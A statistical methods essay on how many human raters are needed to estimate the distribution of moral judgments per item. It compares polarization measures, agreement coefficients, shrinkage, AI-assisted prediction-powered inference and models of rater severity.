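Pavlopoulos and Likas's printed algorithm skips the lowest answer when the peak lies above it. If followed literally, it gives a 5/1/4 split a score of 0.6 but its mirror image, 4/1/5, a score of 0. The formula in *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) includes the lowest answer, so it is the better choice. An even three-way split scores 0 because the bars never rise. *Quantifying Polarization* (Di Martino, Cinelli and colleagues, 2025) points this out for the version without the division.

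nDFU does match what experts mean by polarization. Sixty researchers had judged how polarized fifteen bar charts looked, and Pavlopoulos and Likas found a correlation of 0.90 between nDFU and the average judgment. They then repeated the comparison with smaller groups of experts and concluded that nDFU works with ten or fewer ratings per item. That conclusion doesn't follow, since they reduced the number of experts looking at the charts and not the number of ratings in them. With three raters and three answers, nDFU can only be 0 or 0.5. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos consider it barely useful at that size, and saw little improvement beyond about twenty raters in their own work on group differences.

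The *Opposition Index*, which Zhang and Çöltekin introduce in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, was meant for items with few raters:

Index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of ratings at the low end, the middle and the high end of the scale. The index is 1 when raters divide evenly between the two ends and 0 when one end is empty. It changes more gradually than nDFU, with a score of 0.72 for the 5/1/4 split and 0.28 for the 5/3/2 split. A single careless click can still change it a lot. If four of five raters answer "acceptable" and the fifth clicks "unacceptable" by mistake, the index rises from 0 to 0.4.

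Neither measure is correct on average in small samples, and the errors run in both directions.

| Population (acceptable/unsure/unacceptable) | True nDFU | Average nDFU with 5 raters | True Opposition Index | Average Opposition Index with 5 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/0/50 | 1 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 33/33/33 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 80/10/10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

With five raters, the estimated nDFU of a perfectly polarized population is about half its true value, partly because five people can't split evenly between two sides. The estimate for an evenly spread population is somewhat too high, because its true nDFU is zero, the minimum, and chance can only raise it. I know of no simple factor like K/(K − 1) that would correct either measure.

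 The size of the error depends on the population's shares, which are the very thing the researcher doesn't know.

Zhang and Çöltekin applied the index to about 35,800 posts rated for offensiveness, 5,990 rated for hate speech and 106,000 rated for toxicity. One tweet joked that Donald Trump would enjoy April Fools' Day because fake news was acceptable then. Three raters found it offensive and three didn't, which gives an index of 1. The researchers trained models to predict the ratings from the text alone. The models distinguished items with no opposition from items with a moderate amount, but predicted only about 0.4 when the observed index was close to 1.

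Zhang and Çöltekin attribute the underestimation of high disagreement to the rarity of such items, noisy ratings and differences between raters that don't show in the text. Sampling error probably accounts for a good part of it. If a population divides 60/10/30, its true index is 0.54, but four raters will split two against two, with an index of 1, about 19% of the time. A model that correctly predicted 0.54 for such an item would then appear to underestimate disagreement.

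### Do the standard tests fail at five raters?

Zhang and Çöltekin justify their index by saying that standard tests for two peaks become unstable with around five raters. They don't test this claim, but it can be checked with simple arithmetic.

The *bimodality coefficient* combines skewness (how lopsided a distribution is) with excess kurtosis (how heavy its tails are compared with a normal curve). For n ratings, Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Good things peak in pairs*, give it as

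(skewness² + 1) / (excess kurtosis + 3(n − 1)²/((n − 2)(n − 3)))

Values of the bimodality coefficient above 0.555 suggest two peaks. Five ratings can never score above 0.46, so the coefficient can't detect polarization at K = 5. It also gives that highest score to a 4/0/1 split, which is near agreement, while an almost even 3/0/2 split scores only 0.29. Ten ratings are hardly better, because a 5/0/5 split just passes with 0.57 while a 9/0/1 split scores 0.77. Pfister and colleagues show the same weakness in samples of 100, where a lopsided distribution with one peak scored higher than a similar one with two peaks. Freeman and Dale (2012) had already warned in *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process* that the coefficient may be unstable with ten or fewer observations, and their own simulations started at 250.

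The *dip test*, from Hartigan and Hartigan's *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (1985), measures the largest gap between the sample's cumulative distribution and the closest single-peaked one. With five ratings, a 4/0/1 split gives a dip of 0.1, the lowest possible value, and a 3/0/2 split gives 0.2. Mächler's *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations* simulates 10,000 samples of five from a flat distribution, and 0.2 is at the top of the resulting range. Changing one rating can therefore move the result from no evidence of two peaks to strong evidence.

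More raters would not make the dip test suitable here, because it assumes a continuous scale. With three fixed answers, all ratings fall on three points, and the test counts the empty space between them as a dip. Three "acceptable" and two "unsure" ratings give the same result as three "acceptable" and two "unacceptable" ratings. With enough raters, the test would reject the hypothesis of a single peak for any item on which people disagree.

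The dip test does better on a continuous scale. *Z-Dip* (Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti, 2025) standardized the test and set its threshold using samples of at least 20, because smaller ones gave unstable scores. When the simulated data had two equal, well-separated peaks, the standardized test detected them in 99% of samples of 20 to 50 observations.

Zhang and Çöltekin are right to avoid the bimodality coefficient and the dip test at five raters, although "unstable" understates the coefficient's problems. The two tests can give very different results even in larger samples. The coefficient was above its threshold for two peaks in 78% of 117,457 YouTube comment sections, while the dip test found significant evidence of more than one peak in 3%.

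### Why an agreement coefficient cannot replace these measures

Dataset papers often report one number for agreement, such as *Krippendorff's alpha*:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between pairs of answers to the same item. Dₑ is the disagreement expected between two answers drawn from the whole dataset, regardless of item. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when two answers to the same item agree no more often than two answers to different items.

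Alpha therefore depends on how the items differ. Suppose 90% of people approve of each act in a dataset. Two people disagree about a given act 18% of the time, but two answers about different acts also disagree 18% of the time, so alpha is 0. Replacing half the acts with ones that 90% of people condemn leaves disagreement about each act at 18%, but raises Dₑ to 50% and alpha to 0.64.

Alpha also doesn't measure how disagreement is distributed across acts. It is 0.5 if everyone approves of a quarter of the acts, everyone condemns another quarter and people split evenly on each of the rest. It is almost the same, 0.49, if 85% of people approve of each act in one half and 85% condemn each act in the other, even though no act splits people evenly.

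Gwet's AC1, another agreement coefficient, is less sensitive to one answer being much more common than the others. It still describes a whole dataset with a single number, and James advises researchers to report the spread of answers alongside any such coefficient.

Because alpha averages over items, a large dataset can give a precise value with only two or three raters per item. So a precise alpha is not evidence that there are enough raters per item to estimate the distribution for any single item.

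## Strengthening a small sample with other items or AI predictions

The calculations so far have estimated each item's shares from its own answers alone. In a dataset of a thousand items with five raters each, the other 4,995 judgments also provide some information about each item. Five identical answers to one item are probably luck if nearly every item in the dataset divides people about 60 to 40, but they probably reflect real agreement if most items are settled cases. A researcher can improve each item's estimate by using the answers to other items or by adding an AI model's predictions of what people would answer. Either method can reduce the number of raters needed, though usually by less for contested items than for settled ones.

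### Borrowing from the other items

In the *Dirichlet-multinomial model*, each item has its own population shares, drawn from a *Dirichlet distribution* whose average is common to all items. K raters then answer at random according to the item's shares, as in the multinomial model.

With three possible answers, the Dirichlet distribution has three parameters, α₁, α₂ and α₃, which sum to A. Dividing each parameter by A gives the average share p of that answer. The variance of a share between items is p(1 − p)/(A + 1), so the larger A is, the more closely items resemble each other.

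Researchers estimate the parameters from all items together. Sampling error alone would give the observed shares a variance of p(1 − p)/K across items. Any additional variance comes from real differences between items, and the smaller those differences are, the larger A is. At least some items need two or more raters, because researchers can't separate sampling error from real differences with only one answer per item.

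The best estimate of an item's share for answer i, called the *posterior mean*, is then

(countᵢ + αᵢ) / (K + A)

This amounts to adding A imaginary raters whose answers split the way answers to the average item do. The earlier Bayesian calculation for five identical answers assumed three imaginary raters (α = 1, 1, 1), which gave (5 + 1)/(5 + 3) = 75%. Here the data determine the number of imaginary raters.

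Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, fitted the model to DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety. They obtained α = 5.22, 0.86 and 2.75, which add up to about 8.8 imaginary raters. They don't label the three values, which imply average shares of 59, 10 and 31%. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, report that just over 60% of ratings were "safe", 6% "unsure" and 33% "unsafe", so the values must stand for those answers in that order.

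| Raters' answers (safe/unsure/unsafe) | Observed shares | Estimate with the DICES parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1/0/4 | 20/0/80% | 45/6/49% |
| 2/0/3 | 40/0/60% | 52/6/42% |
| 0/0/5 | 0/0/100% | 38/6/56% |
| 10/0/40 | 20/0/80% | 26/1/73% |

With five raters, the imaginary raters outnumber the real ones, whose answers get 36% of the weight. The imaginary raters can then reverse the plurality answer, as the second row shows. With fifty raters, the real answers get 85% of the weight and the estimate changes only a little.

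The number of imaginary raters strongly affects the estimates, so it needs checking. Pandita and colleagues measured fit by comparing the average shares implied by the parameters with those in the data, and found a mean difference of 2.3 percentage points for DICES. This tests the averages but not the figure of 8.8 imaginary raters. Their parameters for other datasets add up to between 2.7 imaginary raters, for toxic comments, and about 13,400, for a question about job-related tweets with five raters each. With 13,400, the real raters would have almost no influence and every tweet would get nearly the same estimate. Their study used the parameters to simulate datasets and compare budgets, not to adjust individual items. Before adjusting individual items, researchers should hide some of the answers to well-rated items and test how well the model predicts them.

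### What shrinkage gains and what it damages

Pulling estimates toward a common average is called *shrinkage*. If the model is right, shrinkage multiplies the average squared error by K/(K + A). With five raters and the DICES parameters, this cuts the squared error by 64%. The typical error in the "safe" share falls from 21 percentage points to 13, and reaching 13 without shrinkage would take about 14 raters. With fifty raters, the squared error falls by only 15%. Shrinkage suits users who care about the average error over many items, such as developers who train a model on the whole dataset.

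Shrinkage can make the estimate for an unusual item much less accurate. Suppose 85% of the population would call a conversation unsafe, 10% safe and 5% unsure. The observed "unsafe" share from five raters is correct on average, though any one sample is typically off by 16 points. The shrunken estimate averages 51%, so it is typically off by about 35 points.

Moral datasets that consist mostly of settled cases have the opposite problem, because their unusual items are the divided ones. If the parameters are 9, 0.5 and 0.5 for "acceptable", "unsure" and "unacceptable", a 3/0/2 split among five raters becomes 80/3/17%. An act that may divide people evenly then looks fairly uncontroversial, which hides the kind of disagreement a pluralistic dataset is meant to preserve.

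Shrunken estimates also vary too little across items. Under the DICES parameters, the true "safe" share has a standard deviation of 16 points across items, compared with 26 for the observed shares from five raters and 9 for the shrunken shares. Counting contested items from either the observed or the shrunken shares would give the wrong number, but researchers can estimate it from the fitted Dirichlet distribution. Researchers who publish shrunken shares should also publish the raw counts, so that others can apply a different adjustment or none.

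### When one average is not enough

A single Dirichlet distribution fits poorly when a dataset contains both settled and contested items. Suppose half the items divide 96/2/2 between "acceptable", "unsure" and "unacceptable", and the other half divide 48/4/48. The average is 72/3/25, which matches none of the items. A Dirichlet distribution with the same average and the same spread for "acceptable" counts as about 2.5 imaginary raters. With it, a 3/0/2 split among five real raters gives an estimate of 64% acceptable.

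A *mixture* of distributions does better because it accounts for which kind of item probably produced the answers. A 3/0/2 split has a probability of 25% for a contested item and 0.4% for a settled one, so the estimate is 49%. Five "acceptable" answers indicate a settled item just as clearly, so the estimate is 95%. But after a 4/0/1 split, there is a 40% chance that the item is settled and a 60% chance that it is contested. The posterior mean is then 67%, which is again a value that no item has, so reporting both possibilities is more honest.

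Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021), in *SCRUPLES*, tested the effect of fitting a single Dirichlet distribution to data from a mixture. Their dataset contains 32,000 personal stories from Reddit, with a median of eight judgments each about who was in the wrong. In simulations, using the wrong distribution changed their estimate of the best score any model could reach by only about 1%. That is reassuring for an average over the whole dataset, but errors on settled and contested items can offset each other in an average, so the result doesn't show that the estimates for individual items are sound.

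The average can also depend on an item's text. Lourie and colleagues changed the last layer of a neural network so that it predicts a separate set of α values for each story. An ordinary network predicts only shares, so a prediction of 50% could mean either that people are evenly divided or that they agree but the network can't predict on which answer. With α values, 50 and 50 indicate high confidence in an even division, while 0.5 and 0.5 indicate that the division is unknown. Adding real raters' answers to these values would pull each item's estimate toward those of similar texts instead of toward the average of the whole dataset. If the text explained half the true variation between DICES items, the prediction would count as much as about 18 imaginary raters instead of 9. The network must not have been trained on the item's own answers, or those answers would count twice.

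### Using AI predictions without trusting them

*Prediction-powered inference* uses a model to predict how each person would answer, then uses real answers to correct its errors. Suppose 100 raters judge the mother who reads her son's messages, and 64% find it acceptable. A model predicts each rater's answer from details such as age and education, and does the same for 100,000 people in a census file who never saw the question. It predicts 60% approval among the raters but only 55% in the census. The raters seem to include too many people of the kind who approve, so the estimate falls to 64 + (55 − 60) = 59%. In general,

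estimate = observed share + λ × (mean prediction for the population − mean prediction for the raters)

The model's overall bias cancels out. If it overstated everyone's approval by 20 points, both mean predictions would rise by 20 points and their difference would stay the same. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) traces the idea to *control variates* in simulation. A control variate is a quantity with a known average whose error tends to move with the estimate's error. Because its average is known, its error can be measured and used to correct the estimate.

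The weight λ controls how much the predictions affect the estimate. Its best value is the covariance between predictions and answers divided by the variance of the predictions. When predictions and answers are uncorrelated, λ is zero and the estimate uses only the real answers.

*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) reports that if the predictions explain a fraction R² of the variation in people's answers, n raters give about the same precision as n/(1 − R²) raters without predictions. With an R² of 0.10, 100 raters are equivalent to about 111. The 510 raters needed for a five-point margin on all three shares would fall to about 460 if the model predicted each answer that well. Five raters would be equivalent to only about 5.6, and the correction itself is unstable in such a small sample.

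The method needs predictions that differ between people. If a chatbot gives one estimate of public opinion on an item and the researcher assigns it to everyone, the two mean predictions are equal and the method leaves the item's estimate unchanged. The researcher can instead shrink the item's estimate toward the chatbot's, but then the chatbot's bias no longer cancels. Li and Ignatiadis combine the two approaches. They correct the predictions within each problem, then shrink the result toward the mean prediction by an amount learned from all problems.

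### How many raters a prediction is worth

Wei and Zhu tested prediction-powered inference on 83 questions from two large American surveys, with census data on more than three million people. For opinion questions, models trained on earlier survey waves raised the effective number of respondents by 7.5%, and the best language model raised it by 2.8%. For health questions, the trained models raised it by 12.2%, while language models helped about as much as they did for opinions. At the opinion rates, 100 raters judging a moral item would give an estimate as precise as 103 to 108 raters would without the predictions.

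Better language models may not raise these figures much. Li and Ignatiadis point out that even a perfect predictor can't account for the variation between people with identical profiles. Two women of the same age, income and education can disagree about the mother and her son, and no model can predict that difference from those details alone. Using their earlier answers to moral questions might help more.

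Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, found similarly small gains. Language model predictions reduced the mean squared error by 3.6% in a survey on economic behaviour and by 1.5% in an election survey. The best weight for the predictions was zero on 26 of the 68 economic questions and 40 of the 133 election questions. On polarized subjects such as vote choice, Ukraine and Gaza, the model often predicted nearly the same answer for everyone. Also moving respondents to questions that the model was likely to predict badly increased the reductions in error to 11.4% and 10.5%. Predictions may therefore be more useful for deciding which questions need more raters than for replacing raters.

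Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) report a much larger number in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*. They replaced human answers with simulated ones and calculated confidence intervals as if the simulated people were real. More simulated answers make the interval narrower, until it misses the known human average too often. A model's worth is the largest number of simulated answers that avoids this, adjusted for the extra width they allowed. GPT-4o did best of eight models on American opinion questions, at about 58 respondents, but no model was worth much more than 20 on school mathematics. The 58 describes average performance over many questions, and it applies to a new question only if that question resembles the ones tested.

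*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) defines another "equivalent sample size", the amount of training data that a conventional model needs to predict as well as the language model. This number can be large even when the gain in precision is small. In Wei and Zhu's data, GPT-5-mini predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a model trained on 1,000 respondents. The correlation was 0.44, an R² of about 0.2, so adding its predictions to a sample of 100 respondents would give only about the precision of 125 respondents.

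### Why contested items need their own raters

Human answers can correct a model's bias only if they come from the same kind of item as the predictions being corrected. Suppose a model overstates approval by 5 points on settled items and by 25 on contested ones, and four fifths of the items used for the correction are settled. The average correction is 9 points. Subtracting it from every prediction leaves contested items 16 points too high and settled ones 4 points too low. More raters on the same mix of items would make the 9-point estimate more precise but wouldn't remove these errors.

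*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) also concludes that, in general, averaging corrections across related tasks causes bias whenever the model's errors differ between tasks. Its method uses other tasks to learn how predictions relate to human answers, but makes the final correction with answers from the task in question. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) finds that even a small number of human answers can reduce the bias of simulated surveys. For a moral dataset, some of those answers must be about contested items. The answers must also come from the target population, since American raters can't correct predictions about Brazilians.

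High average accuracy can hide failure on contested items. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT matched the majority moral judgment of human raters in 88 to 89% of cases. If one item in ten were contested, a model could reach 88.5% by matching the majority on 95% of settled items and only 30% of contested ones. Even a perfect match with the majority would not show how many raters disagreed with it.

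*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) directly compared human and model shares on 1,618 dilemmas from Reddit, each with about 32 human judgments. The study asked language models about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it. The share of "acceptable" answers from GPT models differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average, and by about 34 points where people were almost evenly divided. On an evenly divided question, a single rater is always off by 50 points and two raters are off by 25 on average. On the most contested dilemmas, these models were therefore more accurate than one rater but less accurate than two. Sampling error in the human shares, about 7 points, explains only a small part of the gap.

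The models often gave a single dominant answer where people disagreed. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found the same tendency in all 25 models it tested. Training may contribute to it. *SimBench* (2025) reports that models trained to follow instructions predict human answers better than base models, which lack that training, where people agree, but worse where people disagree.

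Part of the problem is how researchers question the models. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), models came much closer to human opinion when asked for the whole distribution instead of single answers. On World Values Survey questions, the divergence from the human shares was about 0.04, compared with 0.23 to 0.38 for single answers. Indecision remains difficult to predict, however. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) trained models on a small number of human decisions about who should receive a transplant. The models then expressed indecision more often, but still not reliably in the cases where people were undecided.

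## Separating a rater's habits from disagreement about the item

The formulas for sampling error assume that each answer comes from a different person, but in many datasets the same people answer repeatedly. A rater's stable tendency to answer in a certain way is a *rater effect*. One rater condemns almost every act, another accepts almost everything, and a third clicks "unsure" whenever a case takes some thought. If the first rater condemns the mother who reads her son's messages, we learn little about that case from her answer.

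### Splitting the variance

Suppose a researcher codes "acceptable" as 1 and the other two answers as 0. (She can repeat the analysis for each of the other answers.) Each answer is then a sum of four parts:

answer = overall average + item effect + rater effect + remainder

The item effect shows how much more or less often people accept this act than the average act. The rater effect shows how much more or less often this person accepts acts than the average person does. The remainder covers everything else, such as a lenient rater who happens to be strict about privacy, or a slip of the finger. If the parts are independent, their variances add up:

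total variance = item variance + rater variance + remainder variance

In *Factors Affecting Efficiency of Interrater Reliability Estimates from Planned Missing Data Designs*, Jorgensen, van der Ark and ten Hove used this split to plan a study of how consistently Dutch officials assess young suspects. They point out that the remainder mixes a rater's particular view of an item with measurement error. Separating the two requires the same rater to judge the same item again.

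The rater variance is easiest to estimate in a *crossed design*, where every rater judges every item. The researcher calculates what share of the N items each rater accepts. The variance of these shares across raters equals the rater variance plus 1/N of the remainder variance, so she subtracts the second term to estimate the rater variance.

### Why more items do not replace more raters

Rater effects do most damage to averages over a whole dataset, such as the share of all judgments that come out "acceptable". In a crossed design with K raters, the variance of that average is

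rater variance/K + remainder variance/(KN)

Adding items shrinks only the second term. (A researcher who wants to generalise to other items of the same kind must also add the item variance divided by N.)

If 200 items each divide people evenly between "acceptable" and the other answers, every answer has a variance of 0.25, and none of it comes from differences between items. Suppose one fifth of that variance, 0.05, comes from differences between raters, and the same ten raters judge every item. Differences between raters then add 0.05/10 = 0.005 to the variance of the average, and the remaining variation adds 0.20/2,000 = 0.0001. The average has a standard error of √0.0051, or about 0.071, whereas 2,000 independent ratings would give 0.011. The *effective number of ratings*, which is the number of independent ratings that would be equally precise, is 0.25/0.0051, or about 49.

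Suppose ten raters each judge 200 acts, and one fifth of the variance in their judgments comes from some raters accepting more acts than others overall. For estimating the average acceptance rate, their 2,000 judgments are then equivalent to about 49 independent ones. Doubling the number of acts to 400 would barely raise that figure, and no number of acts would take it above 50, whereas doubling the number of raters to twenty would bring it to 98. One fifth is an assumption, but not an absurd one. If the average acceptance rate is 50%, it means that roughly two thirds of raters accept between 28 and 72% of the acts.

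Collecting the 2,000 ratings from more people makes them far more informative. In the next table, each of the 200 items has ten ratings, and only the number of items each person judges varies.

| Raters in total | Items per rater | Standard error of the overall average | Effective number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 7.1 points | 49 |
| 40 | 50 | 3.7 points | 185 |
| 100 | 20 | 2.4 points | 417 |
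| 400 | 5 | 1.5 points | 1,111 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.1 points | 2,000 |

In every row, the estimate for each item has a standard error of 16 points because ten different people judged it. In the crossed design, however, the errors on different items tend to be in the same direction. If the ten raters happen to be lenient, all 200 acts will look more acceptable than they are, and comparing the items with each other won't reveal this.

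Comparisons between items benefit from a crossed design because a lenient rater raises the shares for both items, so her leniency cancels out of the difference. In the example, the difference between two items has a standard error of 20 points if the same ten people judge both and 22 points if different people do. A small crossed panel is therefore reasonable for ranking acts but poor for measuring how permissive a population is. For both uses, the published interval should reflect the number of people, for instance through a bootstrap that resamples whole raters instead of single answers.

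### Models that look for one true answer

Some models estimate the raters' habits and the answers to the items together. The *Dawid–Skene model* assumes that each item has one true answer and gives each rater a table of error rates, such as the chance that she answers "unsure" when the truth is "acceptable". The calculation usually starts from the majority votes and works out how often each rater departs from them. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the accurate raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. *MACE* (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) is simpler. It assumes that on each item, a rater either gives the true answer or ignores the item and answers from habit, for example by always clicking "acceptable".

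Both models are useful for finding careless raters when an answer key exists, but on a divided moral question they can assign one answer a probability near 100%. Suppose 100 raters, each with an accuracy of 60%, split 60 to 40 in favour of "acceptable". Starting from even odds, each vote for "acceptable" multiplies its odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each vote against divides them by 1.5. The surplus of 20 votes gives odds of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. The model therefore assigns a 99.97% probability to "acceptable" and treats the other 40 votes as errors. With 1,000 raters split the same way, the probability would be even closer to 100%.

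*Cultural consensus theory* comes from anthropology, where a researcher often knows neither the right answers about a culture nor which informants are well informed. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to estimate both from agreement alone. Informant i knows an answer with probability Dᵢ, called competence, and otherwise guesses evenly among L options. Two informants then give the same answer with probability

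DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L

Two informants' answers to a question with L options always match if both informants know the answer, and otherwise match by chance with probability 1/L. The researcher can observe how often each pair matches, which gives one equation per pair. Three informants form three pairs, which is enough to solve for their three competences (each informant's probability of knowing an answer). Larger groups give more equations than unknowns.

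Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The competences estimated from agreement correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the students' real scores. The inferred answers were wrong on one question, where most students believed the star of *Spartacus* was Burton. Answers inferred from just four students, two of whom knew rather little, were right on 37 of the 40 questions.

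The theory also gives the minimum number of informants needed to classify 95% of true-or-false questions at 99% confidence, which is nine if their average competence is 0.7, fourteen if it is 0.6 and 23 if it is 0.5. These minimums don't transfer to estimating a moral judgment distribution. Romney and colleagues explain that so few people suffice because the assumptions are strict, agreement is high, and the aim is to find one correct answer instead of placing questions on a continuous scale. The share of a population that gives a particular answer lies on a continuous scale. Suppose 80% of people give the majority's answer on each item, with different people dissenting each time. Average competence is then 0.6, because 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8. Fourteen raters would identify the majority's answer on nearly all items, but their estimate of the 80% share would have a standard error of 11 percentage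 points.

Romney and colleagues offer a check that moral researchers can borrow. If all informants share one answer key, a factor analysis of their agreement should yield one dominant factor on which everyone scores positively. In Guatemala, 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious, and the first factor explained 69% of the variance against 8% for the second. When 23 people sorted the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold medicine, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and eleven people scored negatively on the first, which shows that the group had no common answer key.

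A moral dataset that fails this check should not be analyzed with a consensus model. If the data show two strong factors, clustering the raters may be worth trying. Passing the check does not prove that a consensus model is suitable. The population with 20% dissent on every item would pass if its majority condemned about half the acts, yet the model would treat every dissenting answer as a wrong guess. Romney and colleagues exclude "idiosyncratic preferences" from the theory and write that such data need other models.

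### Models without an answer key

The *many-facet Rasch model* needs no true answer, but it does need an order. With "unacceptable" as answer 0, "unsure" as 1 and "acceptable" as 2, the chance that rater r gives answer k rather than the one below it follows from

ln(P(k)/P(k − 1)) = bᵢ − sᵣ − tₖ

Here bᵢ is the item's position on a scale of acceptability, sᵣ is the rater's severity, and tₖ is the threshold between the two neighbouring answers. Suppose the thresholds are 1 and −1, which makes "unsure" fairly rare, and the item's position is 1.

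| Rater's severity | Acceptable | Unsure | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (lenient) | 98% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0 (average) | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| 2 (strict) | 11% | 11% | 79% |

In this model, a strict rater is stricter about every act by the same amount. Everyone therefore ranks the acts in the same order, so the model can't describe two people who disagree about whether reading a child's messages is worse than trying marijuana. The model also makes the strong assumption that the answers have an order, as measures of polarization do. The model that Jorgensen and colleagues used for ordered answers has the same limits. It treats each answer as a rough reading of a continuous opinion, which thresholds divide into categories.

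A *multilevel model for unordered answers* drops the order. It takes one answer as the reference, say "unacceptable", and has a separate equation for each of the others:

ln(P(acceptable)/P(unacceptable)) = aᵢ + uᵣ

ln(P(unsure)/P(unacceptable)) = cᵢ + vᵣ

Each item has two values, aᵢ and cᵢ, and each rater has two tendencies, uᵣ for leniency and vᵣ for answering "unsure". The model usually assumes that the tendencies follow a normal distribution across raters, and it estimates their variances and correlation. Separating the two tendencies suits moral data better, because someone who often answers "unsure" isn't necessarily halfway between strict and lenient, but it doubles the number of quantities to estimate. The basic version still assumes that a rater's tendencies are the same on every item. If each rater has judged enough items on each topic, a researcher can let the tendencies vary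 by topic, so that a rater may be strict about privacy and lenient about drugs.

### Is severity an error or a moral view?

Rasch models are popular for grading exams, where correcting for severity is fair because a student shouldn't fail for having drawn a harsh examiner. Jorgensen and colleagues recommend training raters to differ less, which is sensible for assessing young suspects. Whether either remedy suits a moral dataset depends on what a rater's severity represents.

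Two raters can give different ratings only because they use words differently. They may think the same of the mother, but one keeps "unacceptable" for serious wrongs and the other uses it for anything she wouldn't do herself. Counting that as moral disagreement would be a mistake. Rater effects can arise even when people have hardly any opinion about the items. When people rate the beauty of randomly coloured grids twice, their two ratings of the same grid barely correlate (0.07), yet some people give high ratings throughout and others low ones.

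But strictness is also one of the clearest ways moral views differ. A person who thinks every lie is wrong will condemn more acts than a person who objects only to harmful lies. Subtracting her strictness from her ratings replaces her answers with the ones she would have given if she held someone else's moral views.

If a third of the population resembles each of the three raters in the Rasch example, 62% of the population answers "acceptable", 8% "unsure" and 30% "unacceptable". Reporting the answers of a rater of average severity instead gives 79%, 11% and 11%. This correction raises the "acceptable" share by 17 points and cuts pairwise disagreement from 0.52 to 0.36.

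An estimate of a moral judgment distribution should keep differences in rater severity, because strict people are part of the population. If a panel is too strict by chance, the remedy is to recruit more people. Correcting for severity makes sense when the target is different, such as how people rank acts from worst to best.

When different people judge different items, a multilevel model can correct for which raters each item happened to get while keeping real differences in severity. Suppose the mother's case happened to go to ten strict raters. The model can predict how each of the dataset's raters would have answered it, and the average of those predictions estimates the item's shares. This works only if the dataset's raters are, on the whole, as strict as the target population. Setting every rater's tendency to zero in the same model would bring back the error of the 79/11/11 split.

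A designer can also reduce differences in how raters use words by defining the answers in terms of conduct before collecting ratings. "She should not have done it" leaves less room for interpretation than "unacceptable". If doubt remains, a few raters can answer a concrete follow-up, such as whether the mother owes her son an apology. If the strict raters also say more often that an apology is owed, their strictness probably reflects their moral views rather than their use of words.

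### What the models need from the data

Researchers can't separate a rater's habits from disagreement about the item if their file lists only how many times each answer was given per item. They also need to know which answers came from the same person, so each rater needs an identifier, which can be a random code, that stays the same across items and sessions.

Each rater must also judge enough items for her habits to be distinguishable from chance. In the earlier example, chance adds a variance of 0.20/n to a rater's acceptance rate over n items. With fifty items that is 0.004, but with five it is 0.04, nearly as much as the real variance between raters (0.05), so a rater may look strict only by chance.

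Estimating how much raters differ also takes many raters. If rater effects are normally distributed, the standard error of their estimated variance is at least √(2/(R − 1)) times the true variance, where R is the number of raters. This minimum is 47% of the true variance for ten raters and 18% for sixty. With ten raters, a researcher can hardly distinguish a rater variance of 0.05 from one of 0.10.

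Simulations of 356,400 datasets led to a recommendation of at least 60 raters and 30 items for splitting the variance in ratings into components. Each dataset had 20 to 100 simulated people, who rated each of 10 to 60 items twice on a nine-point scale. Precision improved little beyond 60 raters or 30 items. Adding people could not make up for having too few items. With ten items, the estimate of people's consistency from 100 raters was only about as precise as the estimate from 20 raters with 20 items. Extra items mostly improved the estimate of the item variance, while extra raters mostly improved the estimates of the two components that involve raters.

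This advice is a reasonable starting point, but three unordered answers carry less information than nine ordered ones, so a moral dataset may need more. The advice also doesn't cover the shares for a single item. Thompson's formula gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points on an item's three shares, even with sixty raters.

The items that different raters judge must also overlap. If Anna judges only stories about lying and Ben only stories about theft, and Anna condemns more of them, nobody can tell whether Anna is stricter or the lies were worse. A third rater can provide the overlap indirectly by judging some of Anna's stories and some of Ben's. Assigning items at random also helps, because then no rater gets systematically worse acts.

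In a *planned-missing design*, each rater judges only some of the items, chosen deliberately or at random. Jorgensen and colleagues needed one because a single assessment of a young suspect took several working days. They simulated a fixed total of 384 ratings, with teams of two, four or eight raters per suspect and between one and eight suspects per rater. In some versions, nearly 99% of the possible rater–suspect pairs were missing.

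They aimed to estimate reliability, defined as the share of total variance that comes from real differences between suspects. The 95% interval for reliability was on average 0.20 wide with teams of two or four and 0.23 wide with teams of eight. It made hardly any difference whether raters were assigned at random, so that teams overlapped, or kept in separate teams. The number of suspects per rater also made hardly any difference. Intervals were wider when answers fell into three categories (0.23) than when they were on a continuous scale (0.19).

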